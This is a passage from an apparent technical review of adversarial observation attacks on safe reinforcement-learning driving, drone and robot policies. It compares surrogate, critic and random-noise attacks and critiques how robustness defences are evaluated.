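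We can't distinguish these cases from the costs alone. If the final perturbations were close to zero at every budget, the search never started. If they filled the budget and F rose, the problem would be the objective or the horizon. Random noise of the same size would test the policy's robustness, since harmful perturbations must exist if the noise raised the cost.

### The surrogate attack in simulation

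The later version tests the surrogate attack, without restarts, on the MetaDrive driving simulator and on car and drone versions of the Circle and Run tasks. Before the attack, the average cost was at most 1.14 on every task. At the largest budget shown for each task, the attack raised it to 11.9 on MetaDrive, 124.8 on CarCircle, 256.6 on CarRun, 54.8 on DroneCircle and 256.1 on DroneRun.

Fan and colleagues compared attacks on five tasks at three budgets each, for 15 conditions in total. The surrogate attack caused more violations than random noise in 12 of them. The exceptions were CarRun at the smallest budget and DroneRun at the two smaller ones. In seven conditions, including all three on MetaDrive, the surrogate attack also caused more violations than both of Liu and colleagues' critic attacks, which have access to the victim's own networks. In those seven, more harmful perturbations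 existed than the ones the critic attacks found, and the surrogate attack found them with less information.

Another experiment shows why the surrogate attack performed so badly on DroneRun. With ε = 0.10, Fan and colleagues passed the gradients through the victim's policy instead of the surrogate. They also replaced the learned constraint with "scrambled" ones, trained after shuffling the labels that separate the expert's states from the learner's. The first three rows of the table are averages over 20 episodes, and the last row is an average over 50.

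| | CarCircle | CarRun | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
| Scrambled constraint, victim's gradients | 52.8 | 49.8 | 14.9 | 83.9 |
| Learned constraint, victim's gradients | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |
| Learned constraint, surrogate's gradients | 96.8 | 58.5 | 43.2 | 65.6 |

On DroneRun, using the surrogate reduced the cost from 267.1 to 65.6, about half of what random noise achieved. On CarCircle, using the surrogate made almost no difference. This suggests that the surrogate imitated the car well enough for the attack but did not imitate the drone well enough, which is an objective gap.

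The scrambled constraint contains no information about safety, but it beat uniform noise on three tasks. One likely reason is that repeated sign steps push most readings to their limits, while uniform noise uses only half the budget on average. Beating uniform noise is therefore weak evidence that an attack's objective is good.

The cost per episode can't exceed 300, because an episode lasts at most 300 steps and each step adds at most 1. The attack that reached 267.1 on DroneRun therefore missed at most 33 violations per episode through the search, objective and horizon gaps combined, apart from sampling noise. By the same reasoning, the surrogate attack is within 44 of the worst case on CarRun and DroneRun at the largest budget. Local optima can't have mattered much in these conditions. On CarCircle and MetaDrive, the costs are so far below the maximum that this bound is too loose to tell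 us much.

CarRun is the clearest example of an objective gap. Violations there are very rare, and learning a constraint from the attacked policy's own demonstrations sometimes failed. Fan and colleagues repeated the attack on two policies where it had failed, using models trained on another safe policy's demonstrations. With the same victims, search settings and budget (ε = 0.10), the cost rose from 4.9 under the first attack to 102.4 under the second on one policy, and from 0.0 to 129.8 on the other. Testing the latter policy with only the first attack would have revealed no violations.

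Deliberately corrupting the demonstrations had a similar effect. Fan and colleagues expected it might protect the victim, and on DroneCircle it usually weakened the attack. But on DroneRun, at budgets up to 0.10, it made the attack between 2.4 and 25 times stronger. Where the attack became 25 times stronger, the original had caused at most 4% of the harm possible within its budget.

### Falling cost with more frequent violations

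On DroneCircle, the total cost rose with the budget up to ε = 0.05 and then fell. The share of steps with a violation kept rising, from 9.2% at ε = 0.01 to 26.4% at ε = 0.20. Over the same range, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, and no cost is added after an episode ends. With violations on 26.4% of steps, an episode would have to last about 208 steps to match the total cost of 54.8 at ε = 0.05.

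This is a horizon gap, as with the car whose head-on crash ended the episode. The attack scores only the next state, so it doesn't count the violations lost when an episode ends early. At ε = 0.10, the measured total was 43.2. A larger budget can't lower the worst-case total, so this attack fell at least 11.6 short of it, apart from sampling noise.

The total is also a poor measure of safety here, because a drone that comes down early can score better than one that keeps flying and sometimes strays. Fan and colleagues report both measures, but their 15 conditions include only the three DroneCircle budgets over which the total rises.

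An attack can also cause harm without lowering the reward much. On MetaDrive, the average reward under attack stayed between 247 and 256, compared with 256.5 without an attack, while the cost rose from 0.01 to as much as 11.9. On DroneRun, the reward rose with the budget from 829 to 964, while the cost rose from 8.7 to 256. This pattern is expected from Liu and colleagues' argument about reward, although the surrogate attack does not use the reward as its objective.

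### Trials on a robot

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot that uses a camera to drive around an indoor track. An encoder compresses each image to 128 numbers, and the policy receives these along with the robot's speed and turning rate. The attack changes these 130 numbers directly, which assumes that the attacker has taken over the perception software rather than painted marks on the track.

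Each trial was a segment of up to 300 steps. The cost is the share of steps that broke a speed or turning limit or were left undriven after the robot ran off the track. A trial therefore does not score better by ending early, as it can with the drone's total. The table gives results for ε = 0.1.

| Attack | Gradients from | Off-track exits | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
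| Random noise | – | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Action difference | Surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Learned constraint | Surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Cost critic | Victim's critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Action difference | Victim's policy | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Learned constraint | Victim's policy | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

The samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the cost critic's exit rate is about 7% to 65%, and five exits in five trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%. Fan and colleagues pooled runs from four sessions on two days without alternating the attacks, so changes in the robot or the track could also have affected the results. They treat comparisons within a session as the controlled evidence. The learned constraint had the higher average cost in all four within-session comparisons with surrogate attacks designed only to change the action.

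The difference between random noise and the attacks is too large to be due to chance. In a separate test with ε = 0.2, the attack that used the victim's gradients drove the robot off the track in all nine segments, while random noise did so in none of nine.

Other attacks with the same budget succeeded much more often, so the cost critic's weak result is not evidence that the robot is safe. Fan and colleagues report that the critic was nearly flat within the budget and that its gradient mainly reduced the throttle. The fault therefore lies in the objective rather than the search. If F hardly varies within the budget, its global maximum is barely higher than its value at the true observation, so the search gap is small and restarts could not have helped much.

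The type of critic may explain the reduced throttle. The usual attack needs a critic that scores actions, but this victim's critic scored only states. Unless the attack also predicted the next state, it must have searched for false observations that the critic scores as dangerous. A policy given such observations may well slow down. That search would repeat the mistake in the February version's lemma, where the perturbation shifted the state that the constraint evaluates.

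Access to the victim's policy mattered much more for the action-difference attack than for the learned constraint. Without it, the average cost of the action-difference attack fell by 49 percentage points, while that of the learned constraint fell by 17, a drop that chance could explain (p = 0.24). The action-difference attack only tries to change the victim's action, so it depends on the surrogate to predict which way the victim will turn. The learned constraint may need less accuracy, because it favours the same kinds of unsafe motion whichever policy supplies the gradients.

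### Defences that pass one test

The final simulations test attacks on six kinds of policy that Liu and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations. Three kinds were trained on observations perturbed by the maximum-reward attack, the maximum-cost attack or uniform noise. The other three were trained with an added penalty for any change that a perturbation causes in the policy's action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and differ in the attack used to generate the perturbation. The table gives the average cost under Fan and colleagues' surrogate attack with ε = 0.10. They left out one policy that earned almost no reward.

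| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Maximum-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Maximum-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Uniform noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| KL penalty, action difference | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| KL penalty, maximum cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| KL penalty, maximum reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | – |

On CarCircle, policies trained on perturbed observations still had costs between 65 and 72 under the surrogate attack. They would have seemed nearly safe in a test that used only random noise, because the training reduced the cost under noise from 48 to between 0.1 and 15.

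Liu and colleagues had found much lower costs for the policies trained against their two attacks, with averages between 1.4 and 9.0 on Car-Circle under those same attacks. They trained and tested the car policies at a budget of 0.05 and the drone policies at 0.025, so Fan and colleagues' test used two to four times the training budget. The higher costs in that test could come from the larger budget, the different attack or both.

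In the DroneRun column, the ordinary policy's cost of 65.6 comes from an attack with a poor surrogate. An attack using the victim's gradients produced a cost of 267.1 on the same policy, higher than any value in the column. The comparison is therefore misleading, and policies trained on perturbed observations may look less safe only because the surrogate could imitate them more easily.

The most striking result is on CarCircle, where the KL penalty based on the maximum-cost attack reduced the cost from 96.8 to 0.8. An attack using white-box gradients raised it to 7.5, so the surrogate attack had missed most of the possible cost. This is still a large improvement on the ordinary policy, but 7.5 may also be an underestimate because it comes from one objective and a search with one starting point.

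Liu and colleagues' results give a stronger reason for caution. They tested five Car-Circle policies, trained with what appears to be the same method, at half the budget. The average cost was 91.1 under their maximum-cost attack and 87.6 under their maximum-reward attack. The reported spread of about 17 makes it unlikely that any of the five policies was nearly immune. Fan and colleagues' cost of 0.8 came from a single policy, and differences in the policy, the simulator settings or the scaling of the readings could explain the discrepancy. If the set-ups match, though, a weak attack explains the 0.8 better than a robust policy does. Running Liu and colleagues' two attacks on that policy would show which explanation is right.

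Some low costs do reflect safer behaviour. Fan and colleagues also attacked CarRun policies that had been trained with another algorithm, drove more slowly and earned less reward. These policies had zero cost with ε up to 0.10, even when the attack used the victim's gradients. With ε = 0.20, their costs were between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy. A car travelling well below the speed limit needs a larger perturbation to make it exceed the limit. The KL penalty may work partly in this way, since it also came with lower rewards.

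In Liu and colleagues' tests, whether a policy appeared safe depended on the attack used. Policies trained against the maximum-cost attack had average costs of 3.0 or less on all six tasks when retested with that attack, within the limit of 5. Under the maximum-reward attack, their average costs rose to between 5.3 and 13.5 on five of the six tasks, so the maximum-cost attack had not found the worst case on those five. The contrast was greater for Drone-Run policies trained on random noise. Their average cost was 0.04 under the maximum-cost attack, 1.2 under random noise and 33.3 under the maximum-reward attack.

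Running a second attack exposed these failures, but it usually changes the objective and so can't show whether the first search was stuck. An exact search might be feasible for the smallest of these systems. Liu and colleagues' policy and critic for Car-Run each have two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, or 512 units in total, compared with 300 in each ACAS Xu network. Many of those units may stay on or stay off for every perturbation within a budget of 0.05. A verifier might then be able to measure the search gap on a sample of recorded observations.
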